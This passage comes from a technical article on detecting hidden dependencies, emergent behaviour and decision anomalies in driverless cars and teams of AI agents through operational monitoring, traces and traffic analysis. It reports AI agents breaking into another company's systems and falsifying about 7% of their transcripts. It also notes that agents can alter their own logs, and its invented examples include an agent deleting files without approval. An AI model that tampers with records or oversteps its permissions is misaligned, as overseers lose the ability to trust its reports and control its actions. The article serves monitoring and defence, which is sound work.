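# Finding hidden dependencies, emergent behaviour and decision anomalies in black-box autonomous components by monitoring them in operation

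## Black-box autonomous components and why they are hard to inspect

Operational monitoring means recording and analysing a system's behaviour while it does its real work. Engineers have long monitored power stations, aircraft engines and computer networks this way. Driverless cars, delivery robots and teams of AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running code, opening web pages and sending messages) are harder to monitor because they contain parts whose workings their users, and often their makers, cannot understand. Operators have to work out from the recorded behaviour of these parts which ones rely on which, which decisions were abnormal, and what the parts do together that none does alone.

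The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assess the safety of robots, defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil also works without a human, but York would class it as automatic. It reserves "autonomous" for cases with an open environment, a very large range of options, and real uncertainty about the situation or the right response. Some philosophers object even to the word "decision" here. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes. This objection makes little difference to monitoring, so "decision" here means an output that selects one action or interpretation where others were possible.

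"Component" can also mean several things. SCSC (2022), a set of safety objectives from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, distinguishes between the whole platform (such as a self-driving car), a single computation inside it (such as route planning), and the architecture that connects the two (such as a sanity check on the route). An observer has to decide which of these to treat as the component, because each requires different data.

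The definitions below apply at any of these levels. The examples are invented.

| Term | Driverless car | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous component**: a part of a system that chooses actions or interpretations itself | The perception model labels a shape at the kerb as a pedestrian or a lamp post. | A research agent picks which web pages to open. |
| **Black box**: a component whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but whose internal workings are unavailable or unintelligible to that observer | The car maker sends images to a supplier's detector and gets labels back. | A company rents another firm's language model and sees only the text going in and coming out. |
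| **Hidden dependency**: a way in which a component's behaviour relies on another component, a person, a resource or an environmental condition that the design documents do not state | The planner brakes smoothly only while the map server answers within a fifth of a second. | The coding agent's work runs only because a reviewing agent corrects its file names. |
| **Emergent behaviour**: behaviour of the whole system that comes from interaction and does not appear when someone examines each component alone | Three cars from one fleet yield to each other at a junction and none moves. | Two agents undo each other's edits to a shared file all night. |
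| **Decision anomaly**: a choice that breaks a stated rule or departs from the component's usual behaviour in similar circumstances | A planner that normally stops at flashing red signals rolls through one. | An agent that has always asked before deleting files deletes a folder without asking. |
| **Operational monitoring**: recording and analysing a system's behaviour while it does its real work | The operator logs every hard brake on public roads and compares software versions. | A program reads every command the agents issue and alerts a person to unusual ones. |

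### Why inspection fails

The York glossary defines verification as evaluating compliance with a specification. An inspector can verify a conventional brake controller by comparing its code with a document that states how fast the pressure must rise. This comparison is not possible for a learned component such as a pedestrian detector. Its engineers supplied examples, training adjusted the numbers inside the network, and neither a specification nor the code states what counts as a pedestrian. Wood and Rebera add that there may be nobody who knows which parts of the resulting program came from human instructions and which from patterns in the data.

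Writing the missing specification afterwards is hard. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as pursuing objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. A human driver asked to go from York to London fills in the details on the way, whereas a machine's developers have to hand those details over to the machine. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of safety assurance for automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between what people intend and what the specification states the "semantic gap". Monitoring therefore often has to use a component's usual behaviour in place of a specification, which is a weaker standard because the component can be consistently wrong.

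Components are sometimes hard to inspect for commercial reasons. Wood and Rebera, following the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguish systems that are opaque in principle, which no human can understand, from systems that are opaque only in practice, to a user who lacks the means to examine them. A supplier that keeps its design secret makes a component opaque to its customers, even if its own engineers can read the code easily. Wood and Rebera also point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it without notice, leaving the customer with a baseline of normal behaviour for a component that is no longer in use.

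Even an unchanged component can behave in new ways when it receives new inputs. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "triggering condition" for a scenario or input that exposes a weakness in the system. Some are easy to foresee, such as bad lighting for a camera. But Burton and McDermid argue that complex interactions between the environment and the system's own state are difficult if not impossible to predict, and that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain once the vehicle is on the road. They note that the standard doesn't specify how few would be acceptable. The problem is smaller in a closed environment. A robot in a fenced hall with fixed shelves and no visitors encounters fewer unexpected inputs, so inspection can reveal more about how it will behave.

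The remaining difficulty would exist even if every component were fully documented. Suppose a hypothetical car has three components, each of which passes its own tests. The perception model must report a cyclist's position to within 0.4 metres and within 200 milliseconds. A tracker, bought from another firm, is allowed 100 milliseconds to smooth out flicker in those reports. The planner then has a further 100 milliseconds to compute a path that stays 2 metres clear of the position it receives.

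Now a cyclist crosses the road at 5 metres per second. By the time the path is ready, the position it is based on is 400 milliseconds old and the cyclist has moved 2 metres. The perception error can add another 0.4 metres, so the cyclist may be 2.4 metres from where the planner assumed, which is more than the 2-metre clearance. Without the tracker, the total would be 1.9 metres, 10 centimetres within the clearance. The planner's safety therefore depends on the tracker's delay, but no document mentions this dependency. Burton and McDermid call the result a systemic failure, meaning one that arises from interactions between components, or between components and their surroundings.

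Improvements can cause such failures too. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a better model in one stage of a pipeline may make the whole pipeline perform worse. In the imaginary car, a tracker that smoothed more accurately but took 50 milliseconds longer would have this effect. They also note that combined systems often fail because an assumption nobody had challenged is violated. In the car, the assumption is that a reported position is current. Some assumptions hold until demand rises, as robotaxi operators found during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

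### What an observer can see

How much of this anyone can discover depends on access. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. That other evidence can take many forms.

An observer who has only inputs and outputs sees the road scene and the path the imaginary car drove. The observer can count close passes, compare this week's with last week's, and notice one that is unusual for the car. If the component accepts test inputs, the observer can also present the same scene twice and see whether the response changes. But the observer cannot tell which of the three parts is responsible for the car's behaviour.

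Message traffic adds a record of what the components send each other and when. Time stamps would show that the planner starts work on positions that are already 300 milliseconds old. An observer can also use the traffic to see which components supply data to which others, and so begin a dependency map. The map will be incomplete because two components can affect each other without exchanging messages, for instance by competing for the same processor.

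A component's logs hold only what its builders chose to record, such as version numbers, error reports, confidence scores and perhaps the tracker's smoothing setting. For AI agents, they often include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works through a task before acting. Logs can explain much that traffic cannot, but an agent may be able to tamper with them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and no way to query the main model. It also reports their finding that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

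Access to internals means access to the code, the weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations (the values passing through a network as it handles a particular input). An observer with this access can test an explanation by changing something inside the component and watching the output. In the imaginary car, this might reveal why the perception model misplaces cyclists by 0.4 metres, but it would not explain the delay, which does not arise in any single component.

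Most observers have different levels of access to different components. A car maker may have the code for its own planner, record all messages on the vehicle's network, and see only the inputs and outputs of a purchased tracker. A monitoring plan should list the level of access to each component, because access limits what anyone can later conclude about the component.

### Reading a model's internals in late 2026

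A neural network is hard to understand even when its weights are public. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, have recently changed their goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes the change at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable pieces and describing how the pieces interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted actions.

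Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven co-authors, December 2025) sets out this change. One result of the practical approach is that Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes black-box monitoring harder, because much of it consists of reading agents' outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report the same trend in AISI's pre-release tests of leading models. They found that many of the properties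 that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Inspecting a model's internals seems unlikely to replace observing it from outside. A developer can inspect its own model's activations, but a company that rents the model, or buys a sealed detector for its cars, usually cannot. Even understanding every neuron of the perception model would not reveal the tracker's delay. An operator can also record a model's commands, messages to other agents, use of computing time and steering movements, whatever the accompanying text says. These records will matter more if written reasoning becomes less informative.

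### Why testing beforehand cannot settle the matter

The maker can find many of these faults by testing before release, but faults that arise from interactions are harder to find this way, as the published guidance makes fairly clear.

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy organises its guidance by objectives for developers. *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components* covers the need to identify and manage interactions that could lead to unsafe behaviour, since components that each meet their requirements may still produce it together. Under "Approaches for demonstration", the entry reads "To be determined". By contrast, *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, which covers deviations in sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and infrastructure, refers to standard methods such as HAZOP, a structured review in which a team asks how each part of a design might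 depart from its intended behaviour.

One unfinished entry can't support a broad conclusion. Some methods of hazard analysis do start from interactions, including the engineer Nancy Leveson's STPA, which Burton and McDermid discuss. But an analysis on paper can only examine interactions that somebody has thought of.

The Centre's fuller guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers development from the first concept of a system to its verification. The top claim in its model safety argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. However, the activities it describes all take place before deployment, and it excludes both safety management during operation and the additional problems of several autonomous systems collaborating. This is a reasonable division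 of labour, but a developer who follows the guidance in full still needs somebody else's work to support the top claim.

Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021) had identified a related shortage five years earlier. In *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy*, they found limited guidance on integrating new AI-based components with existing systems or with other AI components. They responded with a taxonomy of integration faults, so that engineers who can categorise a fault can look up suitable ways to mitigate it. They presented the taxonomy as a working version that needed further development. It can help testers and operators decide where to look for faults, but it can't show whether a given car or team of agents contains one.

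Testing every combination of components also takes too long. A system of ten components, each with four possible versions or operating modes, has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, running them all takes about two years. A fifth version of one component adds 4⁹, or 262,144, combinations and another six months of testing, so testing cannot keep up with suppliers who retrain monthly.

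Testers can reduce the work by running the components two at a time. This needs only 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 tests, which take twelve hours. It is a sensible first pass, but it would miss the fault in the imaginary car, whose perception and planner are safe together until the tracker is added. Most of the million combinations probably behave alike and don't need to be run, but it is hard to know in advance which ones differ. The million also doesn't include variations in weather, traffic or cyclists.

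In a 2021 paper that grew out of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz and colleagues considered combinations of military AI systems in which one tracks and classifies objects, a second ranks the targets, and a third matches weapons to them. They expected people to combine such systems in ways no developer had anticipated, for example by linking up with an ally's system when the opportunity arose. They concluded that some of the confidence in such a combination has to come from monitoring how the combined system and its components perform, because developers cannot adequately test a combination that does not yet exist.

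This argument was based on the structure of the problem and had no measurements to support it. Horvitz and colleagues wanted monitoring in addition to rigorous testing of the interfaces, and they listed confidence in the emergent performance of combined systems as a subject that still needed research. Their premise has since become more common. Taylor and colleagues now start from the position that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and that this makes it more important to oversee agents while they are in use.

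Monitoring also has a weakness, because it can only detect problems from events that have already happened. At least one cyclist has to experience one of the imaginary car's close passes before anyone can flag them. That is a good reason to keep testing and to learn as much as possible from each event.

### The order of the work

The imaginary car also shows how each monitoring task builds on the one before. The operator must first record the time stamp on every position message as well as the path driven. Those records let the operator map which components feed which and find the tracker between perception and planner. To confirm this suspected link, the operator delays the tracker's output by another 100 milliseconds on a closed track while a dummy cyclist crosses at 5 metres per second, and checks whether the gap shrinks by half a metre.

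On public roads, a monitor can then flag passes that come too close. Someone traces each one to its cause, fixes it, perhaps by making the planner allow for the age of the message, and checks that the fix works in traffic. Finally, someone who did not build the programme should ideally assess whether its monitoring would have caught the tracker's delay if nobody had suspected it.

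## Choosing what to record and where

In the imaginary car, the operator knew to record time stamps on position messages because the fault was given in the example. An operator who doesn't know the fault in advance needs another way to choose what to record, and can rarely keep everything.

A good starting point is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Every safety case rests on assumptions about the surroundings, the components and the people involved. The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems) recommends reviewing these assumptions and monitoring those that safety depends on and that could stop holding in operation. Its example is a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. A car's width also matters to the planner's safety, but it doesn't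 need monitoring because it doesn't change on the road.

For each assumption on the list, the operator finds a quantity that would change if the assumption failed, then chooses the boundary, the point in the system where they will measure it. The entries below are invented.

| Assumption | Quantity to record | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Position reports are at most 200 milliseconds old when the planner uses them | Age of each report when the planner starts work | The planner's input |
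| The road is light enough for the camera | Light level, and the camera's exposure time | Outside the car, and at the camera |
| The supplier has not changed the rented model | Model name returned with each answer, plus the answers to 20 fixed questions each week | The connection to the supplier |
| An agent deletes files only after a person approves | Every deletion and every approval, with the task each belongs to | The file store and the approval page |

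A fault may show up at one boundary but not at another. In the imaginary car, position reports meet the 200-millisecond limit when they leave the perception model, but the tracker delays them, so they miss it by the time they reach the planner. Deletions are better recorded at the file store than in the agent's own log, because the agent may be able to alter its log.

Many teams of AI agents have no written safety case. Their operator can list the assumptions to monitor by asking, for each component, what would have to be true for its output to be safe to act on. No such list will be complete, so it also helps to record a few general details that are easy to record for every component, such as message times, software versions, and memory and processor use.

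### Working through one assumption

Suppose the safety case assumes that the camera's pedestrian detector is reliable when the road is lit to at least 10 lux, roughly the level under ordinary street lamps. The car cannot measure the light on the road ahead, but it has a light sensor behind the windscreen that switches on the headlamps.

Hawkins and colleagues call this kind of substitute a proxy. In their example, a car's wiper sensor stands in for a limit on rainfall. This is acceptable because rapid wiping begins below that limit, so the proxy errs on the safe side. The operator could check the light sensor against a hand-held meter on the road. If the sensor reads up to 30% too high under street lamps, a reading of 13 lux may mean only 10. Sensors also drift with age, so the operator might set the threshold at 15 lux.

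The sensor can also miss brief changes in light between reports. Suppose it reports once a second and the car passes under a bridge 8 metres wide at 50 kilometres an hour. The car is in the dark for 0.58 seconds, so there is a 42% chance that no reading falls in that time and the record shows uninterrupted daylight. The operator can fix this by having the sensor also report the lowest level since its last report. Alternatively, the operator can record the camera's exposure time, since a camera taking 30 frames a second takes about 17 of them under the bridge. Exposure time also reveals a dirty lens, which the windscreen sensor would not detect.

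At dusk the reading may hover around 15 lux and fill the log with hundreds of changes between "light enough" and "too dark". Hawkins and colleagues suggest making it easier to leave the permitted conditions than to re-enter them. The monitor could report "too dark" as soon as the reading drops below 15, and "light enough" only after it has stayed above 18 for ten seconds. The operator should also keep the raw readings so that someone can try other thresholds later.

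All this shows whether the light stayed above 10 lux, but not whether 10 lux was the right limit. To test the limit, the operator also needs to record how far away each pedestrian was when the detector first reported them. If that distance is typically 60 metres in daylight but 15 metres at 12 lux, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour cannot stop in time at 12 lux, even though the light is above the limit.

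### Joining separate records

Telemetry comes in three main forms. A log is a list of timestamped entries about individual events, such as "map server did not respond". A metric is a number measured repeatedly, such as the planner's average response time each minute. A trace links the messages and actions that belong to one task. Metrics take few resources to collect and store and are good for noticing that something has changed, but engineers usually need a trace to find out which tasks the change affected.

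*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample log from a team of agents handling a refund. A policy agent approves the refund and puts its explanation in a field named "reason". The refund service expects a field named "refund_reason_code", and about a third of a second later it rejects another agent's request. Anyone reading only the second agent's entries would look for the fault there. Both agents' entries carry the same trace identifier, so an analyst can compare them and find the mismatch.

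Tracing messages by identifier works only if every component copies the identifier from the messages it receives into the messages it sends. If a black-box component drops it, the trace splits in two and the analyst has to match the parts by time.

Matching by time requires clocks that agree. If the tracker's clock in the imaginary car ran 140 milliseconds behind the perception model's, messages would seem to arrive before anyone had sent them. Two computers can estimate the difference by exchanging a message and a reply. Say computer A sends at 100 milliseconds on its own clock, B receives at 260 and replies at 290 on B's clock, and A gets the reply at 170. Then:

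- B's clock is ahead by ((260 − 100) + (290 − 170)) / 2 = 140 milliseconds.
- The messages spent (170 − 100) − (290 − 260) = 40 milliseconds travelling.

The estimate assumes that travel takes equally long in both directions. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong by up to half the travel time, here 20 milliseconds. Clocks also drift, so the operator should repeat the exchange regularly and store each result with the data.

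### A trace, field by field

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. The trace below is invented but uses OpenTelemetry's names for operations. In it, a coding agent writes a file and then hands over to a reviewing agent. Each of the five rows is a span, the record of one timed operation, and all share the trace identifier 7c1e.

| Span name | Span ID | Parent | Start (ms) | Duration (ms) | Other fields |
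|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent Coder | a1 | none | 0 | 9,000 | Agent version 2.3 |
| chat model-x | a2 | a1 | 20 | 2,900 | Requested model-x; answer from model-x-0611; 3,100 tokens in, 420 out |
| execute_tool write_file | a3 | a1 | 2,950 | 40 | Parser-New.py |
| invoke_agent Reviewer | a4 | a1 | 3,020 | 5,900 | Agent version 1.8 |
| execute_tool rename_file | a5 | a4 | 7,100 | 30 | Parser-New.py to parser_new.py |

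The span name gives the operation and its object. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the "chat" kind as a call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool. The parent field shows which operation started the current one, so the order of events can be recovered even if the clocks are out of sync. Here it shows that the reviewer, not the coder, renamed the file.

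The record of a model call has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. A change in the second may be the customer's only sign that the supplier has replaced the model. A sudden rise in the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, can reveal that an agent is repeating itself. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also require the provider's name and, if an operation fails, an error type. They describe the provider's name as only the recording software's best guess, because one company may pass requests on to another.

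None of the five operations failed, but the last row contains a hidden dependency. Python's normal import statement cannot load a file with a hyphen in its name, so the coder's program works only because the reviewer renamed the file. The coder's own log would show only a successful write.

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods cover activity within an agent well but capture interactions between agents less consistently. They point out that recording what happened at both ends of an interaction is not enough unless the record also shows which agent was dealing with which. They also found that permissions are recorded inconsistently, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether an agent was allowed to do what it did.

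### Getting the records out

The operator can collect these records from inside the agent's software or by intercepting traffic at its edge.

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a tool that works from inside. It wraps each of the agent's public methods (operations that other code can call) and writes one entry when the method starts and another when it finishes or fails. It produces three kinds of record:

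- **Operational** records give the method, a summary of its inputs and result, and the time it took.
- **Cognitive** records hold the prompts, the model's answers, and any plans or reasoning in them.
- **Contextual** records cover dealings with the outside, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

All three carry a trace identifier, a span identifier and a time in UTC, so an analyst can match a written plan to the action that followed it. The tool extracts reasoning only if the model's output separates it from the answer, so the model may have reasoned even when the cognitive record is empty.

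If AgentTrace cannot send its records, it saves them locally and lets the agent carry on. That suits most services, but an operator whose safety case depends on monitoring might prefer the agent to stop. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the tool as low-overhead without giving a measurement. An operator can measure the overhead by running the same thousand tasks with and without recording and comparing the slowest 1% as well as the average. Even a recorder that added only 20 milliseconds would use up the 10 centimetres the imaginary car had to spare without its tracker, because the cyclist moves that far in that time.

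Recording at the edge suits black boxes because it needs no access to the agent's code. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux operating system. The tool captures request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services without changes to their source code. But as Wang, Sun and colleagues note, somebody then has to work out which agent and task each intercepted action belongs to. They found few methods that combine recording at the edge with recording inside the agent. For the coding team, this would mean using both a trace from inside and the file store's own list of changes.

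Suppliers are starting to provide traces. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export in OpenTelemetry's format to its Claude platform in October 2026, as a public beta. Without ready-made support, an engineer has to find places in the agent software to attach the recorder, match operations to standard names, test the result and update it whenever the software changes. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial of a team of AI agents on much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

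The standard is unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for AI to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by August 21. Existing recording software is supposed to keep using the older field names unless someone switches it over. Two components may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss data recorded under the other. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace avoids this.

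Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), open-source software through which components exchange messages on named channels. A recorder saves the messages to a "bag" file, and a separate tool, ros2_tracing, logs when each component starts and finishes handling a message. The standard message header has a time stamp but no task identifier. Analysts can still follow one image through the system because perception components normally copy the camera image's time stamp onto their own output. This works only if every component does so. If the imaginary car's tracker wrote the time at which it finished, a position 300 milliseconds old would appear current.

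### Deciding how much to keep

Raw sensor data soon becomes too much to store. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre for each vehicle in SafeWahr, a German project on automated driving. At 30 kilometres an hour, each vehicle would produce about one terabyte an hour. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries 45 gigabytes an hour, so uploading one hour of driving would take about 22 hours.

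One option is triggered recording, used by SafeWahr, in which the car saves data when an onboard monitor raises a flag. To capture what led up to the flag, a car can hold the latest 30 seconds in memory and, when triggered, save them along with the next 30. At 30 kilometres an hour, each one-minute recording takes up 16.7 gigabytes. Twenty triggers a day produce 333 gigabytes, compared with 6,660 for recording all of a 200-kilometre day.

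A car that records only when triggered saves nothing about events that nobody wrote a trigger for, and it saves no normal driving to compare with the flagged minutes. A sensible compromise is to also save some randomly chosen minutes and a continuous summary of positions, message ages, versions and light levels. At 2 kilobytes ten times a second, the summary takes up only 72 megabytes an hour.

For agents, the usual way to save space is to keep a random sample of traces. Suppose an event occurs 20 times a day, each time in a different trace, and the operator keeps 1% of traces. Each occurrence has a 99% chance of being lost, so the chance that the day's sample contains at least one is

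1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The operator would need about 15 days for a 95% chance of catching a single example. To get that chance within one day, the operator would have to keep 14% of all traces. These figures also assume that the system keeps or drops each trace as a whole. If two agents each choose their own 1% independently, they will both keep their half of a shared task only once in 10,000 times. The agents should therefore base the choice on the shared identifier.

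Choosing which traces to keep by their outcome retains failures much better. The system holds each trace until the task ends, then keeps all those with errors and 1% of the rest. With 100,000 traces a day, of which 2,000 contain errors, it keeps 2,980. This requires memory for unfinished traces, which can be considerable when agents work for hours. The system can't decide earlier because the fields that should be available for sampling at the start of a span under OpenTelemetry's conventions, such as the operation and the requested model, don't show how the task will turn out.

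This method also makes errors look more common than they are. If 12 of the 20 events end in an error, the operator keeps all 12 traces, but has only an 8% chance of keeping any of the other eight. An analyst would probably see 12 cases, all failures, and might conclude that the event always causes an error, when the true rate is 60%. To correct for this, the system should store each trace's chance of being kept, so that the analyst can count every randomly kept trace as 100 traces. The correction works on average over many days, but not for eight events on one day.

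Keeping errors also doesn't help when a harmful task produces none. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that a patient asks to keep the old appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call can return success. In their other example, an agent reimburses a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and every step completes normally. The operator could keep every trace in which a cancellation comes before a confirmation, but only after thinking of that rule. The small random sample is still necessary for faults nobody has thought of.

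### Privacy and outside records

Traces can contain customers' messages, and cars film people who never agreed to it. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of messages and the agent's instructions unless the operator opts in. That protects users, but without the words "sightseeing tour" nobody could discover the wrong reimbursement. An operator can keep the structure of every trace and store the text separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted automatically after, say, 30 days unless someone opens an investigation. Replacing text with a hash, a short code computed from it, still shows whether two messages were identical. Hashing protects short texts such as names only weakly, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

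Records made by others are useful because the monitored component has no control over them. Roadside sensors can check a vehicle's perception, though Aslam and colleagues regard this as an extra layer where such sensors exist. Passers-by also film robotaxis, and websites log agents' visits. These records rarely share an identifier or a clock with the operator's records. If a roadside camera's clock is wrong by 0.4 seconds, a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second appears 2 metres from where the car recorded them, an error as large as the planner's entire clearance. Before comparing the two records, the analyst should align them using an event both captured, such as a traffic light changing.

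### Reasons are a different kind of record

An agent's explanation of its action doesn't establish what caused the action. Suppose the trace shows that the reviewing agent wrote that it was renaming the file "for consistency", and then renamed it. A line in its instructions might have caused the renaming regardless of what the agent wrote. Testing this would require running the task again without that line.

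Wang, Sun and colleagues discuss Watson, a tool that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Its reconstructions may be helpful, but they are less direct than the agent's own explanations. A trace should therefore label reasoning as either written by the agent or inferred by another program.

The same caution applies to an agent's reports about its work. Wang, Pei and colleagues warn that in agent systems, a language model may have produced the monitoring data, so the data can contain the model's errors. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed, the operator should record the result from the program that ran the tests.

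## Working out from recorded traffic which components depend on which

When a black-box component drops the trace identifier, an analyst has to work out from message times which component called which. This is difficult when many tasks overlap.

*Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) presents two methods for working out from recorded messages which component is slowing down which kind of request. They were designed for websites built from several vendors' programs and require no changes to the software. One method needs only the time, sender and receiver of each message, while the other also needs each message marked as a call or a reply.

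Both methods can be tried on an invented trace of three components. A coordinating agent sends questions to a research agent, which looks things up in a document store.

| Message | Times (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Coordinator calls researcher | 0, 20, 200 |
| Researcher calls store | 30, 50, 230 |
| Store replies to researcher | 45, 65, 245 |
| Researcher replies to coordinator | 100, 120, 300 |

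The first two tasks overlap, so the trace doesn't show whether the researcher called the store at 30 milliseconds for the question that arrived at 0 or the one that arrived at 20.

### The nesting method

The nesting method assumes that a component makes its own calls between receiving a call and replying to it. It has five steps:

1. **Pair each call with its reply.** The coordinator's call at 0 goes with the reply at 100, the call at 20 with the reply at 120, and so on. If the messages carry no call numbers, the method gives each reply to the earliest unanswered call, which is wrong whenever a later call overtakes an earlier one.
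2. **List the possible parents of each call.** Any call to the researcher that was open at the time could have caused a call to the store. The store calls at 30 and 50 each have two possible parents, at 0 and 20. The store call at 230 has only one, at 200.
3. **Score the delays.** Each possible parent implies a delay. A call with two possible parents gives half a point to each delay, and a call with one gives it a full point. The store call at 30 gives half a point each to 30 and 10 milliseconds, the one at 50 gives half a point each to 50 and 30, and the one at 230 gives a full point to 30. The totals are 2 points for 30 milliseconds and half a point each for 10 and 50.
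4. **Choose the parent with the best-scoring delay.** The store call at 30 therefore belongs to the question at 0, and the store call at 50 to the question at 20.
5. **Join the calls into paths and average the times.** All three tasks follow the same path. The researcher works for 30 milliseconds, the store takes 15, and the researcher needs another 55 to reply.

The full version also lowers a parent's score if the method has already assigned it a call that overlaps in time with the new one. This helps spread simultaneous calls across different parents.

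### The convolution method

The convolution method ignores individual calls and looks for a delay that keeps recurring between two streams of messages. It divides time into short steps and marks the steps in which a message arrived at a component, and those in which the component sent one. It then slides one set of marks along the other and counts the matches at each shift *d*:

C(*d*) = Σ s₁(*t*) × s₂(*t* + *d*)

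Here s₁(*t*) is 1 if a message arrived in step *t* and 0 otherwise, and s₂(*t*) is defined the same way for messages sent. If a step contains several messages, the value is the square root of their number. A shift counts as a real delay if its total is well above the others, for example four standard deviations above the average.

In the toy trace, calls reach the researcher at 0, 20 and 200 milliseconds. Shifting these times by 30 milliseconds matches all three calls to the store, and shifting them by 100 matches all three replies to the coordinator. No other shift produces more than one match. The method then repeats the process from the calls to the store, finding the store's replies 15 milliseconds later, and from those replies, finding the researcher's replies another 55 milliseconds later.

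The result contains both the correct path and a shorter one in which the researcher answers the coordinator after 100 milliseconds without using the store. Both paths describe the same three tasks. Aguilera and colleagues list these extra paths as a drawback. An analyst who took them literally would think that the researcher does not need the store.

Unlike the nesting method, the convolution method doesn't need replies. In the imaginary car, positions travel only one way, so the nesting method can't analyse this traffic at all. The nesting method also misses cases where a component replies before doing the work, or passes a call on to another component that replies directly to the original caller.

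Regular traffic causes a different problem for convolution. If the perception model reports exactly every 100 milliseconds, shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds all give nearly the same number of matches, and the analyst can't tell which is the tracker's real delay. Irregularities help because when the perception model skips a report, a gap appears in the tracker's output after the real delay.

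### How accurate the two methods were

Aguilera and colleagues could not obtain traces from a busy commercial website. They mostly used traces whose true paths they knew, removed that information, and checked whether the methods could recover it. None of their reported tests used traffic captured passively from a network, although that was their preferred source.

The researchers added a 200-millisecond delay to one server in a simulated website with about 200,000 messages. The convolution and nesting methods both attributed the delay to the right server. The convolution method measured it as 200 milliseconds and the nesting method as 184. Both methods also found a delay they had added to one part of a demonstration web shop.

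The convolution method was tested on two months of one researcher's email, using the record that each mail server adds to a message as it passes through. Between 21% and 29% of the paths it reported were false. Ignoring paths with fewer than 100 messages removed the false ones at all but the coarsest time step, and the method missed none of the common real paths.

Both methods tended to produce many false paths with few messages each, alongside correct paths with many. Discarding the rare paths is sensible when the goal is to speed up a website, but it is riskier when looking for hidden dependencies, because it would also discard a fallback that an agent uses once in a thousand tasks. The nesting method can find such rare calls, though its scoring favours common ones, so it is worth keeping the rare paths and checking some by hand. The convolution method is unsuitable for rare events.

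Accuracy generally fell as more tasks overlapped and as delays varied more. Variable delays are a concern for AI agents, since a language model may answer one request in two seconds and the next in forty, leaving no repeated delay to find. Missing messages did less harm. Losing under 1% of them made no difference to the nesting method, and losing up to about 10% was tolerable. Clock errors also did little harm until they exceeded the real delays plus the allowed tolerance.

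The nesting method processed the simulated website's 200,000 messages in about two seconds, while the convolution method took nearly two hours, although on a slower computer.

### Dependencies without messages

Components can affect each other without exchanging messages. An analyst can look for these dependencies in measurements such as response times, temperatures and error counts. Causal discovery infers from such data which variables influence which, and usually shows the influences as arrows in a graph. Many of its methods rely on one of two ideas.

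One approach is to test for conditional independence. In an invented example, a car's operator suspects that a slow map server causes hard braking, and has 1,000 minutes of records showing how often the car braked hard.

| | Map server slow | Map server fast |
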